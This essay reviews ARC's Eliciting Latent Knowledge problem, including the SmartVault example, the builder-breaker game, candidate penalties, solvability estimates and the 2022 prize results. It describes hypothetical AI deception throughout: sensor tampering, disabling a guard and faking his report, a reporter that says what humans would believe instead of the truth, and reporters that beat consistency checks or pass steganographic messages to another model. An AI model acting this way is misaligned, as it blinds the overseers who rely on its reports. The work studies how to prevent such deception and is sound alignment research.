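# Whether eliciting latent knowledge is solvable: how assessments changed from 2021 to 2025

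## What is the problem, and what would a worst-case solution be?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check its answers. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on alignment theory, posed it in December 2021. The knowledge is "latent" because a trained network may hold and use a fact internally without ever stating it in an output. ARC asked for a training method that would bring out such facts no matter how the network reasons. Nobody has found one, and researchers' views of the odds of finding one have shifted as proposals failed.

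### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem using an imaginary security system. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them. The AI's central part is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecasts, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast would get a good rating.

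Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the rating depends only on the footage. A plan that stops the thief can produce the same footage as one that swaps the diamond for a replica or feeds the camera a false picture. ARC uses "sensor tampering" to mean making the sensors show a good outcome that has not happened. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might tamper with every camera. A guard who walks in to look is another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

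The alternative in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. If a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor can forecast the later footage correctly only if something in its computation reflects the tampering. The model therefore already contains that information, and the owner needs only a simple fact. If the reporter honestly answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

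Developers need questions with known answers to train the reporter. The obvious approach is to use cases where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, including when it clumsily attempts tampering, and hope that the reporter stays honest in harder cases. To show how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, with different variables. A Bayes net is a network in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and probabilities show how strongly. Two very different reporters would then fit the training data.

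The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Let *z* be the predictor's internal state in some case, *v* the footage and actions that a person sees, and *y* the label the person gives. The translator answers T(*z*) and the simulator answers H(*v*). Developers pick training cases that people judge correctly, so T(*z*) = H(*v*) = *y* in every case. Any loss (the measure of error that training reduces) that compares only answers with labels is therefore the same for both reporters, and the labels don't push gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, toward either one.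 When tampering fools the person, however, T(*z*) is "gone" and H(*v*) is "safe".

Mistaken labels make the problem harder. If people mislabel three videos out of 10,000, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator only 9,997. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that after a single wrong label, "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the examples better than "tell the truth." Christiano and colleagues set this difficulty aside because they think that developers could plausibly remove every error from the training set, and that a method robust enough to find the translator would probably tolerate a few errors anyway.

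Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned both observations into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and an AI can learn their pattern, then every agent that does as well as possible under all conditions is a simulator of the evaluator, and none is honest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. This second result is narrower than the title suggests. It establishes a risk without quantifying it, and it does not cover methods that favour one capable agent over another based on how it works inside. It also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That leaves out ontology identification, finding how concepts in the predictor's model correspond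 to human ones, which ARC treats as a crucial part of the problem.

ARC had come to a similar view of behaviour-based training, though without proving a theorem. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's contest for new strategies, advised entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that the loss would probably need a term that depends on the model's internal structure. The two reporters are still the usual way to explain the difficulty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under a range of stricter and looser overseers, uses them to introduce ELK.

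### The game of builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas on paper by playing a game between two roles, which one researcher can play alone. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a way that the predictor and the people might reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
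5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, and may demand more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

The breaker has to find another test case if the builder's objection succeeds; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. Training on easy questions loses its first round to a test case with a pair of mismatched Bayes nets, where the desired reporter is the direct translator and the bad one is the human simulator. ARC hopes the game will end with either a strategy that nobody can break, which would then be ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

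The breaker does not have to show that a test case is likely. Real networks are messier than Bayes nets, so a machine-learning researcher might reasonably ask why a failure on a Bayes net matters. Christiano and colleagues answer that a realistic predictor would probably do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy reasoning but fail on simple reasoning. This seems right for methods meant to be general, but it gives little guidance on how often a given failure would occur.

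Step five does have some effect, and Christiano gives an example in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*. He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms, then noticed that the story contradicts itself, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But an AI that reasons at a high level about some things, though still in terms alien to people, raises the same difficulty without the contradiction.

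To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. The first condition is met if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved. The third is most plausible when the model correctly forecasts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. All three conditions are met if a vault AI forecasts a picture of a diamond because it is about to install a convincing fake, but reports that the diamond is still there.

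Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge. One of their informal criteria is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the model achieves a lower loss because it does. Requiring the answer to be unambiguously wrong excludes many puzzling cases. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it has clearly committed robbery, but replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, and the breaker should not use it as a counterexample. In the discussion below ARC's announcement, Cotra explained that a robber might still use technology no person could understand, provided that people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

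Charlie Steiner, a commenter in that discussion, doubted that the line between ambiguous and unambiguous cases is so easy to draw. What counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, and a planner searching hard for outcomes that look good may find cases where the details of that model matter. ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" but saw no need for one yet, because existing strategies failed in cases that were far from borderline. That is a fair defence of the counterexamples, but it would be a weaker defence of a proposed solution, since somebody would have to judge whether the remaining failures were all borderline.

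### Why the method must be cheap and work in every case

ARC compares a solution with the "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would train without taking special steps to make it honest. The honest version must take about as much computation to train and about as long to run. It must also perform the original task about as well when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra computation it needs would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs.

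The reason for this budget is competition. If planners that nobody understands turn out to be very effective, people will have strong incentives to build them, and a far more expensive honest system would do little to change that. The budget also rules out some otherwise attractive ideas, such as having AI assistants do science until people understand whatever the predictor does. This might work in principle, but training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does could cost much more than training one only to predict the fold, and the same could hold for everything else a predictor learns.

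A worst-case solution is a training method that works for every way the predictor might reason and needs few extra resources. Christiano and colleagues set this standard mainly because a method that depends on people outwitting the AI may work on systems of human ability and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also suspect that the ambitious version could be easier to work on. A researcher can reject a dozen strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and can use toy cases, since a worst-case method has to handle those too. *My research methodology* adds that, in Christiano's experience of theoretical computer science and mathematics, researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they cannot.

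*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that different arguments for assuming the worst can support different conclusions. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message. This is usually false, but a scheme that is secure under that assumption also works when nobody is reading. ARC mostly reasons this way. A different argument applies when an opponent is searching for weaknesses, because even a rare flaw is then likely to be found. A misaligned AI might be such an opponent, but gradient descent is not. The essay notes that if half the models training could produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. A counterexample in ARC's game therefore shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. ARC acknowledged this in its contest announcement, writing that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

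### Four claims that a probability can be about

Published judgements about whether ELK is "solvable" concern at least four different claims, and someone can change their mind about one without changing it about the others.

One claim is that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. In 2021, Christiano put the chance of this at perhaps 50%. His 25–50% in *My research methodology* is a separate guess, at the chance of finding a strategy for alignment as a whole that has no plausible story of failure. That guess covers a wider problem than ELK, and it also depends on what researchers manage to find, whereas a solution could exist without anyone finding it.

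Another forecast is that researchers will make major progress by some date. Christiano gave a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. Such progress could make a solution look less likely. Christiano and colleagues said they would count "a clear sense of why the problem is hard" as a significant advance, and a convincing proof of impossibility would surely qualify too, though it would reduce the odds of a solution to zero.

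Other judgements concern a particular plan. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides one plan into three steps. ARC expected significant progress on two of them within six months, but had no simple story for why the other should be tractable. A plan can fail at one step while other routes stay open, so its failure is usually weak evidence about whether any solution exists. It casts doubt on the whole problem only if every plan would meet the same obstacle. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* raises this possibility for the same difficult step, saying there is "a good chance that it won't be possible (via this plan or any other)".

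The remaining claim is that ELK will prove easy in practice. Training on easy questions might generalize to honest answers on hard ones, or tools for inspecting networks might work well enough to reveal what the systems people actually build know. Christiano and colleagues attribute this hope to many of the people who are optimistic about alignment. They say others expect ELK to be a problem only for superintelligent systems, and hope that weaker AIs will help solve it before then. Either hope could be right even if no worst-case solution exists. ARC wrote in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK", so success with current models is limited evidence that the problem is easy.

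## Why did Christiano give even odds in 2021 when every strategy had failed?

After rejecting the plan of training only on easy questions, Christiano and colleagues tried eight more strategies in their December 2021 report and found a counterexample to each. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. ARC was confident in some of the counterexamples but openly doubted others, and much of its hope came from the ones it doubted.

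### Three attempts at better training data

The human simulator matches the labels on the easy questions because every label comes from a person who sees only the footage and the actions. Labels from someone who knows more might expose it, so one strategy is to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened.

The operator has an advantage even over equally clever observers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An observer thinks of three others, checks them, and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

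The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons better than any observer but uses only human concepts. It looks for signs of all hundred vulnerabilities, so it finds number 9. Perfect reasoning would take too much computation, but the reporter can reason as well as its computation allows. It then misses a human trick only when the predictor misses it too. The translator is also wrong in those cases, so no training case favours it over this reporter. If the vault AI later corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

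AI assistants might help people learn the missing concepts. Several proposals, including debate and iterated amplification, aim to make this help trustworthy by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work as well as anyone could hope. People would then do science with their assistants until they understood the world much better, and could label cases that would baffle an unaided person.

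The counterexample is that science may need far more computation than gradient descent. A developer who keeps to ARC's budget would then run out of computation before people understand everything the predictor does, and a reporter that uses only the improved human concepts would fit all the labels but miss the most sophisticated tampering. ARC claimed only that this gap in computation was plausible. Christiano and colleagues allowed in a footnote that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the counterexample.

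Their last data strategy, imitative generalization, is meant to close the gap by using gradient descent to choose what people should believe. A model learns to predict the forecasts that a person with AI assistants would make after adopting a proposed change to their picture of the world. A search then finds the change that leads to the best forecasts, penalizing changes the person considers improbable. People would adopt that change and use their updated picture to run the vault and label the results.

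The model that best predicts the footage may not include diamonds or robbers. Ideally, the search would add a theory of transistors and leave everyday objects unchanged. In the worst case, it would discard the familiar variables or change what they mean. Changing their meaning could be worse, because people might not notice. They would then have a model that predicts the footage extremely well, but they wouldn't know how to use it to label anything else.

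### Ontology identification

An ontology here is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world. ARC uses "ontology identification" only for cases where the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that somehow corresponds to the human one.

Christiano and colleagues thought they might still find a way past the mismatch. They compared the problem to being given the program that runs our universe by aliens who are simulating it. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules from scratch. With the program, people could watch it produce a picture of themselves walking around, and the right correspondence might "click into place" within a few years. But ARC wanted to explain how people would recognize the right correspondence for any predictor, and it could not. A naive search for a reporter could still return the human simulator.

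The standard illustration of a mismatch between human and AI concepts is a person who thinks about solid objects and an AI that thinks about atoms. ARC found this useful for building examples but did not think it very likely. It also imagined an AI that predicts society using alien principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Its main worry was a messier mismatch, in which people might not recognize the AI's concepts as concepts at all. The language models of 2021 gave this worry some support, because researchers could recognize some of the computations inside them but could not recognize many others. Christiano and colleagues also thought it possible that these models thought mostly in human concepts that nobody had located yet.

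ELK includes harder cases than this. While making a forecast, a predictor might train a smaller model, perhaps to simulate some objects more quickly. The smaller model would also have latent knowledge, and an honest reporter would have to solve a miniature ELK problem to extract it. Ordinary training might instead produce a reporter that trains a miniature human simulator, since that would be enough to match the labels. ARC grouped such cases under "learned optimization", in which the trained model itself runs a learning or planning process.

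ARC had three rough ideas for these cases. People might locate the inner model and apply an ELK method to it themselves. The reporter might have to back each answer with a certificate as evidence, such as "the fastest function that answers the training questions well gives this answer". Or a good enough method might work on inner models unchanged. Christiano and colleagues thought learned optimization might be straightforward once they had solved ontology identification, or might contain most of the difficulty. They could not say whether ontology identification was 50% of the remaining problem in ELK or only 5%. Almost all of their reported work was on ontology identification.

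### Five penalties meant to favour the translator

Since better data could not separate the two reporters, ARC turned to regularizers, penalties that favour one kind of reporter over another that fits the data equally well. Training then minimizes

*answer loss* + λ · *R*(reporter),

where *R* is the penalty and λ sets how much it counts. When the labels contain no errors, the translator and the simulator have the same answer loss, so training favours whichever has the lower *R*. The task is to find an *R* that is lower for the translator no matter how the predictor works.

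A penalty on complexity is the simplest candidate. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single question, in which case a translator would need very few definitions but a simulator would still need most of its model of the person.

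The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, but the translator's definitions may get longer. To count the people in a room, the translator might need a fairly short definition if the predictor tracks solid bodies, and a much longer one if it tracks molecules, atoms or fields. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator.

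Christiano and colleagues worked through a version of this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally. To report one of these objects, a translator has to store its pattern of cells, and that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so with large enough objects, the simulator may be both simpler and faster. ARC conceded that the physics example was not very realistic and could not go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. It thought other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and that translation might already be complex for existing networks.

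Penalizing computation time looks more promising. A simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while a translator may be able to look the answer up. A large predictor is a problem here too, because if it has 10¹³ nodes, a lookup may involve so many of them that it takes more computation than simulating a person. But the translator also has an advantage that could grow with the predictor. It can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, while a simulator that tries to reason as well as possible about a hard case may have to redo much of it.

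The breaker therefore needs an additional assumption, that the training questions do not require very hard reasoning. Recovering a message from its encrypted form is very hard, but the predictor probably couldn't do it either, in which case the translator would gain nothing from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a cleverly chosen dataset on which translation takes the least computation to get the right answers.

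Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The simulator needs the forecast of the footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use variables computed earlier. ARC proposed to penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, and also for its own computation, so that it could not avoid the penalty by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether a person will see the rip.

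The breaker changes the order of events so that the robber first rigs the camera perfectly, and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has inferred the rigging, it can predict that no person will believe there was a theft, but not yet whether there will be one. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly does best by stopping when it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. Here it answers "safe". This is a clear failure, but unlike a plain human simulator, the bad reporter also searches for arguments that the diamond really is safe, so it must contain something like the direct translator.

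ARC's fourth penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of those predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. If it finds the diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, its answers will be meaningless when it is attached to a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

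This may look like a trick, but there is a reason for it in terms of description length. If one already has the human model, an account of how human concepts map onto the predictor also describes much of the predictor. Let *K* be the number of parameters needed to specify a pair of models together. The hope is that

*K*(predictor, translator) < *K*(predictor, simulator),

even when the translator is more complex than the simulator on its own.

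The breaker responds with a simulator that memorizes a description of its predictor. Before each question, the simulator checks one random part of the predictor against the description, and it gives nonsensical answers if they don't match. It therefore works with only one predictor and avoids the penalty on reporters that work with many. The checks take very little time, and storing the description takes few parameters if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor can be simple to describe and still be large enough to defeat the penalty on complexity. For example, a simulation of physics can have an enormous number of nodes that all obey the same few laws.

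Christiano and colleagues noticed a weak point in this argument. A good predictor also needs to know how the world is likely to start out. This knowledge includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology, and it is not simple to describe. They did not think this would rescue the method, but wrote that "the question isn't completely settled."

### Checking answers against one another

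The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. A person might notice that a reporter describes tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical one, and that the cases differ only in whether people could detect it. Other signs are statistical, and Christiano and colleagues gave a numerical example.

Suppose that, over some set of inputs, the vault AI has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Let *X* be an action that looks innocent, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering after *X*. People can see *X* but do not understand its significance, so they put the chance at 1%. After *X*, the predictor therefore predicts about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while people predict only 2%.

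A human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and the explanation from the human model. Whenever the diamond looks safe, it considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The two reporters' answers after *X* come out as follows:

| Probability after *X* | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | below 1% |
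| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The simulator's answers make the two events look negatively correlated, because a person who has explained the footage with one event doesn't need the other to explain it. Trainers could penalize this artificial correlation without knowing how the tampering works.

A dishonest reporter would now have to give consistent answers across inputs without being told which ones the trainers will compare. Christiano and colleagues drew an analogy with interactive proofs in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In these proofs, a weak verifier questions powerful provers that may lie. A verifier can check many more claims by questioning two provers that cannot communicate than by questioning one, because neither prover sees what the verifier asks the other.

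The breaker describes a reporter that cheats anyway. It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjusts the answers to offset them. To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations about the footage are wrong. A model of intermediate size could find many of these errors with far less compute than running the predictor on many inputs. If the human model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹²*N*, a model of size 2*N* would use almost no compute by comparison.

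Christiano and colleagues called their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They thought it quite possible that some check would give honesty a large computational advantage. But the cheating reporter could also end up looking more consistent than the honest translator, and they had "very little idea" whether this would be fatal to the approach.

### Why ARC remained hopeful

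ARC had at first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favours the translator over the simulator. By December 2021 it believed several of its techniques could do this for the simplest version of the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a collection of technical ones. If there was, they did not think anyone had produced a counterexample that cleanly captured it.

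One of their ideas for building on the partial successes was to combine the speed penalties with imitative generalization. If the penalties are good enough, even a dishonest reporter has to translate internally to answer quickly, as in the case of the robber who rigs the camera first. Developers could have people with AI assistants play the same penalized game, instead of producing that reporter by gradient descent. The people would use whatever learned information helps them score well, including the translator and some misleading shortcuts. They could later drop the shortcuts and use the translator to answer honestly.

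ARC thought it plausible, "though still <50%", that it could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain knowledge of translation. That figure covers only one step of the idea. People would also need the learned information in a form they could use, and getting it into that form might take more resources than building the information directly into a network.

Another idea was to shorten the translator. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, a full definition of "diamond" would be very long. It might be enough to say that a diamond is a configuration of quarks that is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and then search for a function of the predictor's state that fits. A few facts might pick out diamonds uniquely, while a simulator has to include everything people believe about them. This would help most when the predictor is simple to describe,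 which is the case in which the penalty on reporters that suit many predictors fails. However, the human simulator also fits the facts about diamonds, so the search needs a simple restriction that rules it out, and ARC did not know whether one exists.

ARC was probably most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The translator's answers match this expectation because something inside the predictor makes diamonds stay put. In a very simple network, this might be a strong connection between a neuron for "diamond at ten minutes" and a neuron for "diamond at eleven minutes". The simulator's answers match it instead because imitating a person involves searching for a story in which diamonds stay put.

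One way to use the difference is to treat the reason as evidence. Let *M* be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the human's concepts to the predictor's, and let *r* be the reason that an investigator finds for the reporter's consistency. The investigator compares

P(*r* given *M*) / P(*r* given a random reporter)

with how improbable *M* was to begin with. A high enough ratio suggests that the reporter is honest. Finding a search for consistent stories inside the reporter would lower the ratio, because the search would produce consistency whether or not the concepts matched. A cleverer cheat might not escape either, since the reason for its consistency would often be its own reasoning about what the trainers expect.

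Christiano and colleagues admitted that the idea was vague and that they had no good account of what a reason is. ARC's later work on heuristic explanations is largely an attempt to provide one.

### Whether these grounds support even odds

The 50% was Christiano's own estimate. Christiano and colleagues noted that they held different views, but gave no figures for Cotra or Xu.

The eight failures are weaker evidence against the estimate than they may seem, because the authors chose simple strategies to explain the problem and demonstrate their method. They put the ideas they liked best in an appendix and said that these lacked clear counterexamples. Shortly afterwards, ARC wrote in its contest announcement that it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. The two statements are compatible if the ideas in the appendix were not yet definite enough to count as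 strategies. But in that case, the lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence for the estimate, since the breaker cannot find a counterexample to a method that nobody has specified.

The failures also look more closely related than "a slew of technical difficulties" suggests. The simulator's complexity and computation time depend mainly on the human model, which has a fixed size, while the translator's depend on the predictor, which the breaker can make arbitrarily large. The breaker uses this difference to defeat the penalty on complexity, and it is also a large part of the arguments against the penalty on computation time and against consistency checks. Combining several penalties does not obviously help, because one enormous predictor with simple laws can undermine most of them.

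A similar failure came up in the comments on ARC's announcement of the report. A reader proposed measuring the distance between a human's state and an AI's state by whether they lead to different observations. ARC replied with the example of a tampered vault in which a box plays out exactly what the human model predicts. By the proposed measure, this state would be zero distance from the one in which the diamond is safe. ARC also doubted a possible repair, which relied on undetectable tampering starting the same way as detectable tampering, but it was "not at all confident" that the repair would fail.

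However, ARC's doubts about its own counterexamples arose mostly where this pattern is weakest. Hard questions and consistency checks might make the simulator's computational demands grow with the predictor too. This seems to be the report's best reason for optimism, because it identifies a specific way the breaker's usual argument could fail. But it only justifies looking for a suitable dataset or check, and ARC had neither.

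ARC's failure to find a fundamental obstacle is harder to weigh. It would be strong evidence that the problem was solvable if a thorough search would probably have found an obstacle, but ARC was working with informal arguments on a problem it had not formally defined. ARC also had no general argument that the problem was solvable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had no precise account of what a translator should do in general, or even of why one should exist.

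Christiano's general outlook may partly explain his even odds. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary of an earlier interview, he believed that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. This inclined him to think that AI safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy. He also gave at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety, a broader problem than ELK, on paper in advance. On this view, a problem that has resisted a few attempts still has a good chance of being solvable if nobody has proved it impossible. But the comparison with ordinary algorithmic problems is loose, because researchers can prove a problem impossible only after stating it precisely, and ARC did not expect a formal definition of ELK until somebody had solved it.

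The solution also has to cover more than ontology identification, which is a further reason for caution. Suppose, for illustration, that ontology identification and everything else were two independent hurdles, each equally likely to be cleared. A 50% chance of clearing both would require about a 71% chance on each, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The penalties' partial successes bear directly only on ontology identification, which by ARC's account might be as little as 5% of the remaining difficulty.

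ARC thought that ELK for learned optimization was "reasonably likely to be solvable", but its ideas there were preliminary. Its practical advice was less hopeful. If someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. They thought these methods might plausibly work in practice for ontology identification, but expected them to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models with learned optimization. That was a judgement about the tools of 2021, and better ones could exist, but it means that the 50% depended heavily on ideas nobody had yet had.

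Even odds were therefore a reasonable way to express ignorance. The evidence didn't justify near certainty either way, but it would have supported 30% or 60% about as well.

The short-term forecasts had a firmer basis than the 50%. Christiano put the chance of major progress within a year at 25%, and the authors as a group were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, whether or not it brought a solution closer. These forecasts are consistent, since progress can be significant without changing the whole picture. The main evidence for both was ARC's rapid progress so far. The authors expected that if they eventually got stuck, it would be in a very different place. A group that keeps finding new ideas can reasonably expect to find more for a while. Rapid progress is weaker evidence for the 50%, because researchers can also make rapid progress against simple counterexamples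 when the full problem has no solution.

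## What did the prize contest and outside critics add in 2022?

In January and February 2022, ARC offered the public prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. Nobody sent in a solution, but the entries gave ARC new strategies to test for counterexamples, and people outside ARC commented on them.

### What an entry had to survive

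Entrants faced a single imaginary world with all the features that had defeated ARC's own strategies. In this world, successful tampering might be impossible to discover afterwards. ARC accepted a strategy if it worked there, or if the entrant could argue that some of the world's features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. A strategy could therefore win a prize even if the breaker could defeat it, as long as doing so required adding something new to the world.

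A proposal that met this standard earned $5,000. ARC reserved $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. It also paid for ideas it already knew, because one of its main aims was to support people while they learned about the problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had given four people retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 for earlier ideas, and new entries also had to survive the counterexamples to those ideas. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several ways of using extra evidence to catch tampering. Trainers could install sensors that the predictor never has to forecast and show the readings to the people who label the cases. The breaker responds with a human simulator that forecasts every sensor, including the hidden ones, whose positions it may infer with little computation from the owner's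 past behavior.

Trainers could instead ask a model what a hypothetical sensor would show. But all the training data would come from real sensors. If the model can detect that a described sensor does not exist, it might most naturally predict what happens after someone types a false description, rather than what the sensor would show.

A second AI could also design experiments to expose tampering. But an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors and produce suspicious evidence in a vault where nothing was wrong, so trainers might treat a vault as suspicious only if a short experiment exposes a problem. In its reply, ARC supposes that after 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering, it takes *N* steps to undo the work and reveal it. Tampering that lasts 200 steps can then be exposed in 10, but tampering that lasts 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose. It takes only 200 steps to tamper with an untouched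 vault, so the vault with 3,100 steps of tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

The last idea was to look for covert tampering that begins the same way as visible tampering. The breaker imagines an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any small change to the plan shuts the AI down, so no similar plan leads to visible tampering.

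### The results

The first round covered 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and led to seven awards totaling $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average prize, excluding honourable mentions, was about $7,800. Nobody received $50,000, which suggests that no entry was both new to ARC and either very promising or hard to break. ARC admitted to many fuzzy judgement calls and slightly inconsistent standards, so the difference between a prize and an honourable mention does not mean much in any single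 case.

### Useful answers and hidden messages

A human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that treats that state as a random number and uses it to pick one of the stories a person would find possible after watching the footage. Its answers vary widely but give the owner no information, and it takes about as little computation as a plain simulator. ARC gave the proposal an honourable mention.

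The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward answers that are useful to another AI. In the usual version, a second model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), and the reporter scores well if its answers help. Randomly chosen stories would help little if the second model had limited computation, because that model could not work backwards from the story to the activations.

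But the two models can develop a code. Suppose, for illustration, that the diamond is safe in 95% of cases. An honest answer to "Is the diamond safe?" then carries on average

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

of information. A reporter with two ways of wording each answer can send a full bit through its choice of words, and can use that bit for whatever the second model finds hardest to guess. It can also send a full bit by answering arbitrarily when a person would be unsure. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is known as steganography. ARC thought that channels like these were essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals they could defeat.

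Better entries tried to close the channels a reporter could use to send a message through its answers. They removed differences in wording or used questions with few possible answers, and they penalized inconsistent answers. To defeat such an entry, the breaker needs a reporter that can send its message while keeping its answers consistent.

Suppose a person who has seen the footage thinks eight stories are equally likely. The stories differ in whether the camera is showing a false picture, which of two doors somebody used, and whether a guard was in the next room. If the models number the stories from 0 to 7, the reporter can send three bits by choosing which story to tell. To send 1, 0, 1, it answers every question as if story 5 were true. Its answers pass the consistency checks because story 5 is possible. If the first bit stands for whether the picture is false, the reporter will say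 the camera has been tampered with whenever the message begins with 1, whether or not that is true.

With 2^*k* such stories, the reporter can send *k* bits. ARC's simplest example of a free detail was what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Trainers can avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but where tampering is plausible, some relevant details will always be impossible to determine from the footage.

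Finding a full story that fits the footage and also encodes a given message may take too much computation. ARC argued only that this is feasible in some conceivable cases, and it awarded these proposals prizes because it considered this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption". Still, the reward measures only how much the answers help another machine, so it does not stop the answers from changing meaning if a code works better.

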